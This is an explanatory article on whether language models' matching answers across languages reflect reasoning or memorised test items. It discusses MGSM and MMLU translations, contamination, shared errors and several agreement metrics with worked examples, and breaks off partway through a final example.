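# Agreement Across Languages as Evidence of Reasoning or Memorisation in Language Models

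## What does it mean for a model to give the same answer in every language?

Most large language models can answer questions in dozens of languages. To test how well a model works outside English, researchers often ask it the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Some take matching answers as a sign that the model works from the question's meaning, since only the wording changes between versions. Others object that a model can memorise an answer from training text in one language and give it in all the others.

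A problem from a school arithmetic test illustrates the disagreement. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins, and sells the rest at a market for $2 each. How much money does she take in each day? The table gives the first and last sentences of the problem in three languages. The English and Spanish come from the *MGSM* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of tests for language models, and the German comes from *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022).

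| Language | First sentence | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? |
| German | Janets Enten legen 16 Eier pro Tag. | Wie viel Dollar nimmt sie täglich auf dem Bauernmarkt ein? |
| Spanish | Los patos de Janet ponen 16 huevos por día. | ¿Cuánto gana en dólares todos los días en el mercado de productores? |

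Sixteen eggs minus three minus four leaves nine, and nine eggs at $2 each sell for $18. Suppose a model gets the three versions of the question in separate conversations and answers 18 every time.

An *item* is a test question together with its correct answer, here the duck problem and 18. The German and Spanish versions are *translated variants* of the item, which pose the same problem in another language and have the same correct answer. A model shows *invariance* on an item if it gives the same answer in every language the item is in, as this model does on the duck problem.

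### Where the translated tests come from

The duck problem is part of MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which Shi and colleagues built from GSM8K, a set of English word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They took the first 250 problems of the GSM8K test set, each of which needs two to eight steps, and paid professional translators to put them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers who signed a promise not to use machine translation. The agency had a second translator check a random sample and compared the translations with the output of popular translation programs. The answers stayed in Arabic numerals, so they are written the same way in every language.

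Arithmetic suits this kind of test because its answers do not depend on where the question comes from. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, contrast it with medicine, where the recommended drug can differ by region, so a model might give two different answers that are both correct.

The variants contained errors despite careful translation. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions that strong models kept missing and found translation errors that change the correct answer. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, but the German version discounts every glass after the first. Four glasses then cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that solves both versions correctly will give different answers. A widely used scoring script also read 2.000 as two, although it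 means two thousand in some languages. After the team corrected the questions and the script, GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 98.4%. According to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), the corrected edition changed 15.8% of the questions on average.

The other widely used family of translated tests is based on MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. OpenAI's version, MMMLU, has professional translations into 14 languages, according to LLM Stats, a site that tracks test scores. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) notes that Global MMLU covers 42 languages but was partly translated by machine. It also lists MMLU-ProX, a harder version in 29 languages. These tests cover a much wider range of material than MGSM, but much of MMLU asks about facts specific to one culture, such as American law, and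 translating the questions doesn't change that. The model also picks from a short list of answers, so its answers are much more likely to match across languages than when it has to produce a number itself.

### Agreement and accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of items that a model gets right. *Cross-lingual agreement* is the share of items on which its answers match across languages, whether those answers are right or wrong. (Researchers compute agreement in several ways, and the choice affects the result.)

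In the duck problem, a model can give the same answer in every language and still be wrong. A model that overlooks the muffins will count 13 eggs for sale and answer $26. If it does this in English, German and Spanish, its agreement on this item is perfect and its accuracy is zero. Another model might give the correct answer, $18, in English and Spanish but answer $26 in German, which would make it more accurate but less consistent.

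When accuracy is close to 100% in two languages, agreement between them is also high, because each question has only one right answer and two right answers always match. On the repaired version of MGSM, Peter and colleagues found that GPT-5 got all 250 items right in Japanese and 246 (98.4%) in French, so its Japanese and French answers must match on exactly 246 items. Here, high agreement adds no information beyond the accuracy figures. Some researchers therefore look at *agreement on errors*, which is cross-lingual agreement counted only over the items the model gets wrong. There are many possible wrong answers to the question about Janet's income, so if a model answers 26 three times, the match needs a separate explanation.

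### Three ways to arrive at the same answer

The model that answered 18 in all three languages may have worked the problem out. For these tests, *reasoning* means working out the answer from the content of the question, so that the answer changes when the content does. If the ducks laid 17 eggs, there would be ten to sell, and a reasoning model would answer 20 instead of 18. This definition leaves open whether the model understands eggs or markets in anything like a human way, and it does not require the model to go through the same steps in German as in English. If the model did reason, its answers match because the three versions describe the same situation, which has one correct answer.

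The model may also have memorised the answer. The duck problem and its solution have been on the web in English since 2021 and in ten other languages since 2022. A *memorised association* is a stored link from a question, or from its gist, to an answer, which a model can use without working the answer out. Translation replaces nearly every word of the problem but keeps Janet, the 16, the $2 and the unusual combination of ducks, muffins and a farmers' market. If the German text triggers a link that the model formed from the English text, the model will answer 18 without subtracting anything. Such a model might still answer 18 if the problem were changed so that the ducks lay 17 eggs.

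A translation error in MGSM shows how hard it can be to tell reasoning from memorisation by the answers alone. In one problem, a man walks a certain distance on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday, but the German translator wrote Thursday instead of Tuesday, so strictly speaking the question no longer made sense. Most models still gave the expected answer, and Peter and colleagues conclude that the models deduced what the translator had meant. The models may have done so, as a human reader would, but a model that had stored the answer to the English problem would also have given the expected answer.

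A model may also give matching answers because of a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option in a multiple-choice question, which requires neither understanding the question nor remembering it. If the translators keep the options in their original order, this model's answers will match perfectly across 42 languages. With four options, it will also be wrong about three times in four, so the habit is easy to detect. It is harder to detect in a model that answers most questions properly and chooses the first option only when it has nothing better to go on, because its accuracy will look good and its wrong answers will still match across languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues decided against using Global MMLU in their study partly because multiple-choice formats allow shortcuts of this kind. MGSM is much less vulnerable to them, since a model that answered 18 to every question would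 get almost all of them wrong.

A model can combine reasoning and recall. It could recall from the English text that the duck problem calls for two subtractions and a multiplication, then carry them out on the numbers given. It could work out an answer in Spanish, which it handles well, but rely on memory in Telugu, which it handles badly. It could also reason about 200 of the 250 items and remember the answers to the other 50. It is therefore sensible to ask how much reasoning and recall each contributed to a test result, and the answer may differ from item to item.

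### Contamination, and what would rule it out

Memory can only help a model with items it was trained on. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In *translated contamination*, the training data contains the item in a different language from the one used in the test. For example, a model might be trained on the problem about Janet in English and tested on it in German.

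Outsiders can rarely check whether a model saw a test item in training. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 recent model releases and found that developers reported a contamination test for only three. None of those tests looked for leakage from one language to another. It is therefore safer to call an item *exposed* if the model saw it, or may have seen it, in any language during training. By this definition, all of MGSM and all of the translated MMLU tests are exposed for a current model, although the same review found much stronger signs of actual leakage for MGSM than for Global MMLU.

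Matching answers on items the model has already seen cannot by themselves distinguish reasoning from memorisation, because both predict them. The remedy is a *clean held-out control*, a set of items that match the test in kind and difficulty and that the model cannot have seen in any language. For MGSM, somebody would have to write new word problems of two to eight steps, translate them, and keep every version away from the model until the test. If the model's answers agree across languages as often on the new problems as on the old ones, that agreement does not depend on having seen the items before. If they agree less often on the new problems, something about the old items was raising agreement.

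### Why it matters outside English

This dispute matters beyond specialists because there is little other evidence about what models can do in languages such as Swahili or Marathi. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which together contain 242 datasets. Counting each language of each dataset separately, they found that 56% of the material was translated from English and 36% originated in the language itself. The ten languages with the most digital text have tests in a median of 14 kinds of task, while the roughly 160 with the least typically have tests in one to three. A single leaked set of English questions could therefore raise scores in dozens of languages at once, and many of those languages would have few other tests to check the scores against.

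Scores have become very high. When MGSM appeared in 2022, the best system, Google's PaLM, averaged 55% across the languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU over 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. This average doesn't show whether the model makes the same errors in every language, because the missing 6% could be the same questions in each language or different ones. It also doesn't separate reasoning from memory, because Global MMLU has been public since 2024 and the model, whose training data run to June 2026, may have seen the questions.

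Tests written in each language offer a partial comparison with translated ones. INCLUDE collects questions from regional school and professional examinations in 44 languages. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on the translated Global MMLU. The 2.7-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much memory contributes to the higher score, because the tests cover different material and INCLUDE's questions have also been on the web for some time. INCLUDE also cannot be used to measure agreement across languages, because its questions have no counterparts in other languages.

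Smaller models that anyone can download perform less evenly across languages. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), an extension of MGSM, the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 27B gets 98.4% of the original items right in English, 91.9% in Swahili and 87.5% in Japanese. It would be odd for a model to be worse at Japanese than at Swahili, so faulty items or scoring may explain part of the low Japanese score. But Enevoldsen and colleagues, who checked their problems with native speakers and adapted currencies and units to each language, still found a large gap between languages. They estimate that an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

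Sapenov and Savelka conclude that modern models "can reason effectively across all evaluated languages". They tested models on 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds' school skills, using the official translations into 43 languages. When set to reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.6% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 95.7%. Claude's worst language was Greek, at 88.0%, or three wrong out of 25. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 got only 78.9%, which supports their conclusion, because a model that was only recalling answers should not have lost so much accuracy. But Sapenov and Savelka copied the questions from public web pages, which exist in all 43 languages, and had no unpublished questions for comparison. Either model may therefore have been trained on the Greek or Kazakh version of a question as well as the English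 one.

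## Why might agreement across languages be a sign of reasoning?

If you ask a colleague who is fluent in French and English whether something is true, you expect the same answer in both languages, because the colleague is thinking about the facts, which don't change with the language of the question. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) builds a test for language models on this expectation and uses it to argue that a model of the time fell short. The same argument explains why people are impressed when a model passes.

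### The argument from meaning

An English sentence and a German one can describe the same situation without sharing any words, and if they do, they are either both true or both false. Someone who understands both sentences will judge them alike. So if a model understands a question in both languages, it should answer both versions the same way. If its answers differ, the wording must have affected them.

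A careless translator could also cause a mismatch by changing the meaning of the question. Ohmer and colleagues therefore have the model translate each question, then answer the original and its own translation in separate requests. If the answers differ, the model has treated the two versions as equivalent when translating and as different when answering. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding depends on the form of the question as well as its meaning.

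They borrow the term "sense" from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who observed in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses, meaning that they present it in different ways. They use the term loosely, counting every translation or rewording as a new sense, whereas Frege allowed two expressions to share one.

### The experiment on GPT-3.5

The team tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, which was far weaker than today's models. They used two public test sets. In PAWS-X, the model has to determine whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence states that the Tabaci River flows into the Leurda, and the second states that the Leurda flows into the Tabaci. GPT-3.5 classified this pair correctly in English but not in German. In XNLI, the model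 has to determine whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-3.5 translated both the instructions and the sentences. The table shows the share of items on which its answer to the translation matched its answer to the original.

| Translation | PAWS-X | XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| English to Chinese | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| German to English | 0.86 | 0.63 |
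| Chinese to English | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A model's output is partly random, so some answers would change even if the question stayed the same. To measure this, the team asked GPT-3.5 the English questions twice. Its answers matched 99% of the time on PAWS-X and 98% on XNLI, so randomness explains very little of the disagreement between languages. Even translating the one-line PAWS-X instruction into German, while leaving the sentences in English, reduced agreement to 0.93.

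Bad translations don't explain much of the disagreement either. The team scored each translation with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference version. Agreement was almost unrelated to this score. When they translated only the PAWS-X sentences into German, agreement was 0.85 over all items and 0.86 over those that scored at least 50. They also read all 329 PAWS-X items on which the English and German answers differed, and half of the XNLI ones. In 78% of the PAWS-X cases and 86% of the XNLI cases, they found no ambiguity, mistranslation or similar fault that could account for the difference.

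In one of the XNLI mismatches, the first sentence lists famous jazz clubs in Culver City and Hollywood, and the second denies that Los Angeles has any. GPT-3.5 recognised the contradiction in English, but in German it answered that the first sentence implied the second. The researchers suspect that English text mentions that Culver City is in Los Angeles more often than German text does, so the model could use the fact more easily in English.

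### The 2024 follow-up

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) extended their method, which they call "multisense consistency". They tested a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 in German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and also had it reword questions in English. Alongside four standard test sets, they used simple factual questions with open answers, which are less likely to match by chance. When asked for writers' years of birth, GPT-3.5 gave the same year in English and in translation 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 87% when it answered the English question twice. Rewording a question in English could reduce agreement as much as translating it. For questions about Olympic downhill medallists, answers to two English wordings agreed only 61.5% of the time, compared with 89% for an exact repeat.

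GPT-3.5 also tended to do better when the language matched the subject. When asked about Dutch writers in Dutch, it was almost four percentage points more accurate than its average on those writers across all the languages. This is more direct evidence that some of its knowledge was tied to a language.

In the detailed results, three of the tasks had very different levels of agreement between English and the four translations.

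| Task | Agreement with English |
|---|---|
| Give an element's atomic number from its symbol | 99–100% |
| Give an element's atomic number from its place in the periodic table | 68–71% |
| Add two random numbers written out in words | 19–45% |

The main comparison excludes the first and last tasks. GPT-3.5 got nearly all of these right in English, so agreement on them mostly measures its accuracy in the other language. But the order of the tasks is striking, because agreement was almost perfect when GPT-3.5 had to recall facts such as helium's atomic number and collapsed when it had to add random pairs of numbers, whose sums it is unlikely to have memorised.

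There are other reasons for the gap. The symbol He is the same in every language, whereas number words are long and unfamiliar. GPT-3.5 mistranslated 19% of the Swedish pairs, and it may have had more trouble reading the numbers than adding them. Even so, choosing the task that required the most reasoning by its agreement would have given the wrong answer.

### Are shared errors better evidence?

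A model could learn a correct answer separately from English and German text, so its answers in the two languages may match without being connected. Ohmer and colleagues argue that this is much less likely for a wrong answer, since the model would have to learn the same mistake twice. They therefore regard a shared error as stronger evidence that the model uses the same internal representation of meaning in both languages.

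On PAWS-X, agreement between English and German was 0.89 for items that GPT-3.5 first answered correctly in English and 0.67 for items it first answered wrongly. The authors took the lower figure as a sign that GPT-3.5 had worked out some of the correct answers separately in each language.

PAWS-X is a poor test of this idea because it has only two possible answers. If the model is wrong in both English and German, its answers have to match. GPT-3.5 got 77% of the items right in English and 76% in its own German translation. Together with the agreement figures, these accuracies are enough to calculate how many of every 1,000 items it got right in both languages, in only one, or in neither.

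| | Right in German | Wrong in German | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 685 | 85 | 770 |
| Wrong in English | 76 | 154 | 230 |

GPT-3.5 went from right to wrong on 85 items and from wrong to right on 76. But the 85 are only 11% of the items it got right in English, while the 76 are 33% of those it got wrong. Most of the gap between 0.89 and 0.67 therefore comes from the model being right much more often than wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of whether it learned correct answers separately.

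The Chinese results support the same conclusion. Overall agreement with English was lower for Chinese than for German (0.76 against 0.84), but agreement on errors was higher (0.71 against 0.67). If agreement on errors measured how much two languages share, GPT-3.5 would have linked English more closely to Chinese than to German. The higher figure is more likely due to GPT-3.5 being worse at the task in Chinese, where it got 66% right, so an item it missed in English was more likely to be wrong in Chinese too. If it had got every Chinese item wrong, agreement on errors would have been perfect.

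The German and English errors were still connected. 67% of the English errors recurred in German, compared with the roughly 24% expected if the errors had been independent. This connection may come from matching words rather than from a shared understanding of the sentences. GPT-3.5 answered "yes, they mean the same" to 58% of the English items and 62% of the German ones, although "yes" was correct for only 45%. Combined with its accuracy, this implies that nearly four in five of its English errors were wrong "yes" answers. A model that checks whether two sentences contain the same words, but gives too little weight to their order, would make such errors. It would also repeat them in German, because the two river sentences share their words in German too.

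XNLI has three options, so two wrong answers can differ. The published figures imply that when GPT-3.5 was wrong in both English and German, it gave the same wrong answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it had chosen randomly between the two wrong options. But GPT-3.5 again overused one answer, which weakens this apparently stronger support for the argument. It chose "implies" for 48% of the English items and 62% of the German ones, although that answer was correct for only a third. "Implies" was also always option A, so the model may have favoured the first option regardless of its content.

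Some wrong options attract almost any model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that, on its test, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

 

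*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes these matches to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive but wrong option. Separate models can have similar training data, but they do not share an internal representation. Matching errors in one model's English and German answers are therefore informative only if they are more common than matching errors between two different models.

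Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong because the test is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. If such a question is translated into ten languages, a good model will make the same "error" in all of them.

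A shared error can also be a memorised association. To illustrate the difference between agreement and accuracy, Ohmer and colleagues use an example in which a model gives the capital of Morocco as Marrakesh, instead of Rabat, in both English and German. A strong association between Morocco and one of its most famous cities would be enough to produce this match. If an association learned in one language is available in another, the model would only need to have learned the mistake once. Other researchers have directly tested whether associations transfer between languages in this way.

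The argument from shared errors is strongest when the question is open-ended and the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. In the 2024 addition task, for example, GPT-3.5 answered 678 in German, Italian and Dutch when the correct sum was 778. The model probably had not memorised this wrong total, so a common flaw in how it read or added the numbers is a better explanation. The match may still be partly coincidence, because GPT-3.5's answers were often wrong by a multiple of 100.

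### Does a fresh translation protect against contamination?

Ohmer and colleagues describe their method as "data-contamination-proof". The model writes a new translation for each test, so that translation cannot already have been in its training data. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising an exact German text.

However, a new translation does not change an item's content or its answer. In a new Spanish translation of the duck problem, the ducks would still lay 16 eggs and the answer would still be $18. The English questions in PAWS-X and XNLI had been public for years when the team tested GPT-3.5, so the model may have seen them, and translating them does not undo any such exposure.

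The wording was not entirely new either, because German versions of both test sets were already public. GPT-3.5's German translations shared many phrases with them, scoring 56.5 on BLEU against the published version of PAWS-X and 41.4 against that of XNLI. Two good translations of the same sentence will always overlap, so these scores aren't evidence of copying. But a model that had memorised the published German text would also have memorised many of the phrases in the "fresh" translations.

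This weakness has little effect on the 2023 finding that GPT-3.5's answers often differed between languages, even on questions it may have seen. It would matter much more if a model passed the test, because memory could then explain the result. To rule out memory, researchers would need new questions as well as new translations.

### From wording to reasoning

If a model understands questions independently of their wording, its answers should agree, but agreement can have other causes. Ohmer and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that such experiments mainly provide "negative evidence", and that even a perfectly consistent model might have mastered each form of the question separately.

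When a model's answers agree across languages more often than chance, fixed habits and tempting options would predict, we can fairly conclude that they do not depend much on the wording. This rules out a crude kind of memorisation, in which the model recognises a particular string of English words and completes it, but the model may still have memorised an association between the gist of a question and its answer. Reasoning, in the sense used here, means that the answer changes when the content does. A translation test keeps the content fixed, so it cannot show whether the answer would change if the content did.

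*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested models on reworded problems in several languages. The models typically solved more than 70% of them in at least one of ten attempts, and the paper presents this as evidence of "genuine reasoning processes". But a reworded problem has the same answer as the original, so a model that has memorised the gist could also do well. The paper also includes a more suitable test, which changes the numbers in the problem so that the memorised answer is wrong.

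Models' written working gives another reason for caution. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the written solutions of six recent models in seven languages, using only pairs in which both answers were correct. Average similarity was between 0.77 and 0.86 when the solutions were compared as whole texts, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when they were compared step by step. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but two English versions of a question also led to more similar working than an English version and a translation. This is evidence against a single method behind the matching answers, but not against reasoning, because a problem can have several valid solutions and a model's written working may not reflect how it reached the answer.

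A correct answer can also come with working that doesn't support it. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answers from about 65,000 responses to Global MMLU questions and had another model judge which answer the remaining text supported. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, the text didn't support the model's answer in 3.0% of English responses and 13.3% of Korean ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the judging model chose the same answer as human annotators in only 62.5% of a sample of 24. But some of the unsupported answers were correct, and these would still count towards agreement.

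Developers can also train a model to give the same answers across languages. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for doing so. One version uses the English answers as the target, so if an English answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake in every other language. High agreement in a model trained this way may show only that the training worked.

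## How is agreement across languages measured?

Agreement can be calculated in several ways, which can give quite different figures for the same model answers. The table shows invented answers to five multiple-choice items, each with options A to D.

| Item | Correct answer | English | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | B | B |
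| 5 | A | D | C | B |

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of items on which the answers in two languages match:

pairwise agreement = items with matching answers ÷ all items

English and German match on items 1 to 4, so their agreement is 80%. Spanish matches each of them on items 1, 2 and 4, so its agreement with each is 60%. With more than two languages, researchers often average the agreement over all pairs, which gives 67% here. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise agreement for a test in 61 languages, which form 1,830 pairs.

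A stricter measure is the share of items that the model answers alike in every language:

all-language agreement = items with the same answer in all languages ÷ all items

In the table this is 60%. It cannot be higher than the lowest pairwise figure. Adding a language can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so a result for three languages is not comparable with a result for 42.

Agreement on errors also depends on which errors are counted. The earlier breakdown of GPT-3.5's English and German answers to 1,000 PAWS-X items gives three different figures, depending on this choice.

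| Items counted | Number | Matching wrong answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in English | 230 | 154 | 67% |
| Wrong in at least one language | 315 | 154 | 49% |
| Wrong in both languages | 154 | 154 | 100% |

The 100% is meaningless because PAWS-X has only two options, so any two wrong answers to the same item must match. With more options, the most direct way to see whether errors match is to count only the items that are wrong in both languages. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, count items that at least one of two models gets wrong and split the result into two factors: how often both models are wrong, and how often their wrong answers match when both are. The same split works for two languages, and it separates missing the same questions from giving the same wrong answers.

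### Comparing whole rankings

A model often gives some probability to several answers, and its first choice doesn't show the others. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) therefore proposed RankC, which compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers to a question in two languages. Each question has about ten candidates. For the question of who Steve Jobs worked for, they include Apple, Nintendo and Yahoo.

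For each number *j*, from 1 up to the number of candidates *K*, RankC takes the top *j* candidates in each language and calculates the share that the two lists have in common, written P@j. It then takes a weighted average:

RankC for one item = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_K × P@K

w_j = e^(K − j) ÷ (e^(K − 1) + e^(K − 2) + … + e^0)

Each weight is about 37% of the one before, so the first choice matters most. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all items.

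Qi and colleagues give an example with three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. The model ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

| j | Candidates in both top-j lists | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Italian, English, Russian | 1 | 0.09 |

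The result is 0.88, even though the correct answer is English and the model was wrong both times, because the measure is designed to count matching mistakes. An older measure left them out by dividing the number of items correct in both languages by the number correct in at least one.

RankC scores are harder to interpret than simple percentages. With ten candidates, a model whose first choices always match across languages will score at least about 79%, because a shared first choice also appears in both top-two lists, both top-three lists and so on. Qi and colleagues calculate this minimum as 63% and treat scores around that level as highly consistent, but a model that scores 63% must have some first choices that differ.

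The score also depends on the number of candidates. Two random top-*j* lists drawn from *K* candidates share *j*/*K* of their members on average, so random rankings score about 16% with ten candidates and 38% with four. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-7B scores 39% on factual questions with about ten candidates and 66% on MMMLU, which has four options. Some of that gap comes from the number of options.

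Han and colleagues decided against RankC for multiple-choice questions because the order of the rejected options is often irrelevant and can distort the result. RankC also requires the model's probability for every candidate, which the developers of closed models often don't provide.

### Matching free-text answers

A program can compare numbers and option letters directly. Names and sentences are harder to compare because the same answer is written differently in Japanese and Spanish, so researchers often ask another language model, called a judge, whether two answers match. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the question and both answers and asks whether the answers "convey the same core information".

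The judge can miss a match. One question asks which company built a certain district, and the answer key gives PRECONSA, short for Promotora de Construcciones, S.A. If a model gives the short name in one language and the full name in another, the judge has to recognise them as the same company.

A judge can also be too lenient. Suppose a model dates an event to 1892 in English, to 1897 in German and to "the 1890s" in Spanish. The judge might accept the Spanish answer as a match for both of the others, although the English and German answers contradict each other. All-language agreement then has no clear value for this item.

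Diskind and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen judgments by hand and found no errors. The true error rate could still be about 3%, and it could be higher in languages that the judge handles badly. If each question has a single correct answer, researchers can also easily check the judge automatically. Two correct answers must match, and a correct answer can never match a wrong one, so any other verdict is a mistake by the judge.

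The choice of judge can also affect the marks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that answered like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An unrelated model that is given the correct answer is therefore a safer judge.

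For long answers, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, first translate everything into English, where automatic evaluators work best. Their evaluator splits each answer into claims and checks what share of them the other answer supports. It checks in both directions because a long answer could support every claim in a very short one, even if the short one leaves out most of the content. In one example, a model explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English, but its Hindi answer came to only 85 words in translation.

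Gupta and colleagues estimated how much error this method adds by translating English answers into ten other languages and back, then comparing them with the originals. A perfect method would score 1, because the content should not have changed. The scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish, so a model could appear less consistent in Japanese than in Spanish because of the measurement alone. The check probably overstates the problem, since it translates each answer twice and the real procedure translates it only once.

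A simpler option is to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how similar the lists are. Qi and colleagues do this for open-ended questions in their 2026 comparison, but they warn that similarity only approximates agreement. Two long answers that differ in a single date may get a very high similarity score.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

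The chance baseline is the agreement to expect if a model's answers in different languages were statistically independent. Start with a model that guesses at random among *K* options in *L* languages. Its first answer can be anything, and each of the other *L* − 1 answers has a 1/*K* chance of matching it:

chance of the same answer in every language = (1/K)^(L − 1)

With four options and three languages, this is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16.

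Most models do better than guessing. Suppose a model has accuracy *p* in every language, and its errors are spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong options. There are two ways for all its answers to match:

- They are all correct, which has probability p^L.
- They are all the same wrong option. The model picks any particular wrong option with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), so it picks that option in all *L* languages with probability ((1 − p)/(K − 1))^L. There are *K* − 1 wrong options, which gives a total of (1 − p)^L/(K − 1)^(L − 1).

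The chance baseline is the sum of the two:

p^L + (1 − p)^L/(K − 1)^(L − 1)

For two languages with different accuracies, p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance becomes p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1). Goel and colleagues derive this version to compare two models, but the calculation is the same for one model in two languages.

If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly in each of two languages, the baseline agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, so agreement of 65% would be unremarkable. The model's agreement could be anywhere between 60% and 100%, depending on how far it makes the same errors in both languages.

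| Errors in the two languages | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The model never misses the same item in both | 60% |
| Errors are independent | 65% |
| The model misses the same items, but picks wrong options at random | 87% |
| The model misses the same items and picks the same wrong options | 100% |

In the first row, the model gets 20% of the items wrong in one language and a different 20% wrong in the other, so its answers differ on 40% of the items.

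Researchers often rescale agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A positive result can occur without anything linking the two languages, such as a shared memory, because some items are harder than others. Suppose that half the items are so easy that the model always gets them right, and that it has a 60% chance on each of the others, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If its answers in the two languages are independent on every item, they agree on all the easy items and on 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 41%, of the hard ones, which makes 71% overall. This is five points above the baseline of 65%, and chance-corrected agreement is 0.15.

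Assuming that errors are spread evenly causes a similar problem. If one wrong option on each item attracts 80% of the errors, independent wrong answers will match 66% of the time instead of 33%. At 80% accuracy, this doubles the expected agreement on errors but barely changes overall agreement, because the model is rarely wrong in both languages.

Tieman and Markou address this by measuring how tempting the wrong options are. For each question, they calculate how often two wrong answers from other models match, and use that figure instead of 1/(K − 1). The same approach would work for languages, and other models' accuracy on each item could help estimate its difficulty. But if the other models trained on the same leaked items, they may have memorised the same wrong answers, and a baseline built from them would hide part of the effect of contamination.

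These baselines will be useful for interpreting a study of exposure to test items in Arabic, discussed later.

### Separating agreement from accuracy

Perfect accuracy guarantees perfect agreement, so agreement tends to rise with a model's accuracy. With four options and two languages, the agreement expected by chance is 33% for a model with 50% accuracy and 90% for one with 95%. If a new model's answers agree across languages much more often than an old model's, the reason may only be that the new model is more accurate.

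Han and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing agreement by the model's average accuracy in the two languages. This works poorly when accuracy varies a lot. A perfect model scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that guesses at random among four options has 25% agreement and 25% accuracy, so it also scores 1. The independent model with 80% accuracy scores 0.82, less than the random guesser.

Diskind and colleagues have a better way to test whether a new method of questioning a model makes its answers more consistent across languages or only more accurate. They sort every pair of answers into one of three groups: both correct, one correct or neither correct. They then calculate how often answers agreed in each group under the old method and apply those rates to the new method's groups. This gives the agreement they would expect if the new method had changed only accuracy.

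The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 multiple-choice items in two languages.

| | Both correct | One correct | Neither correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, items | 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Old method, matching answers | 500 | 0 | 120 | 620 |
| New method, items | 700 | 150 | 150 | 1,000 |
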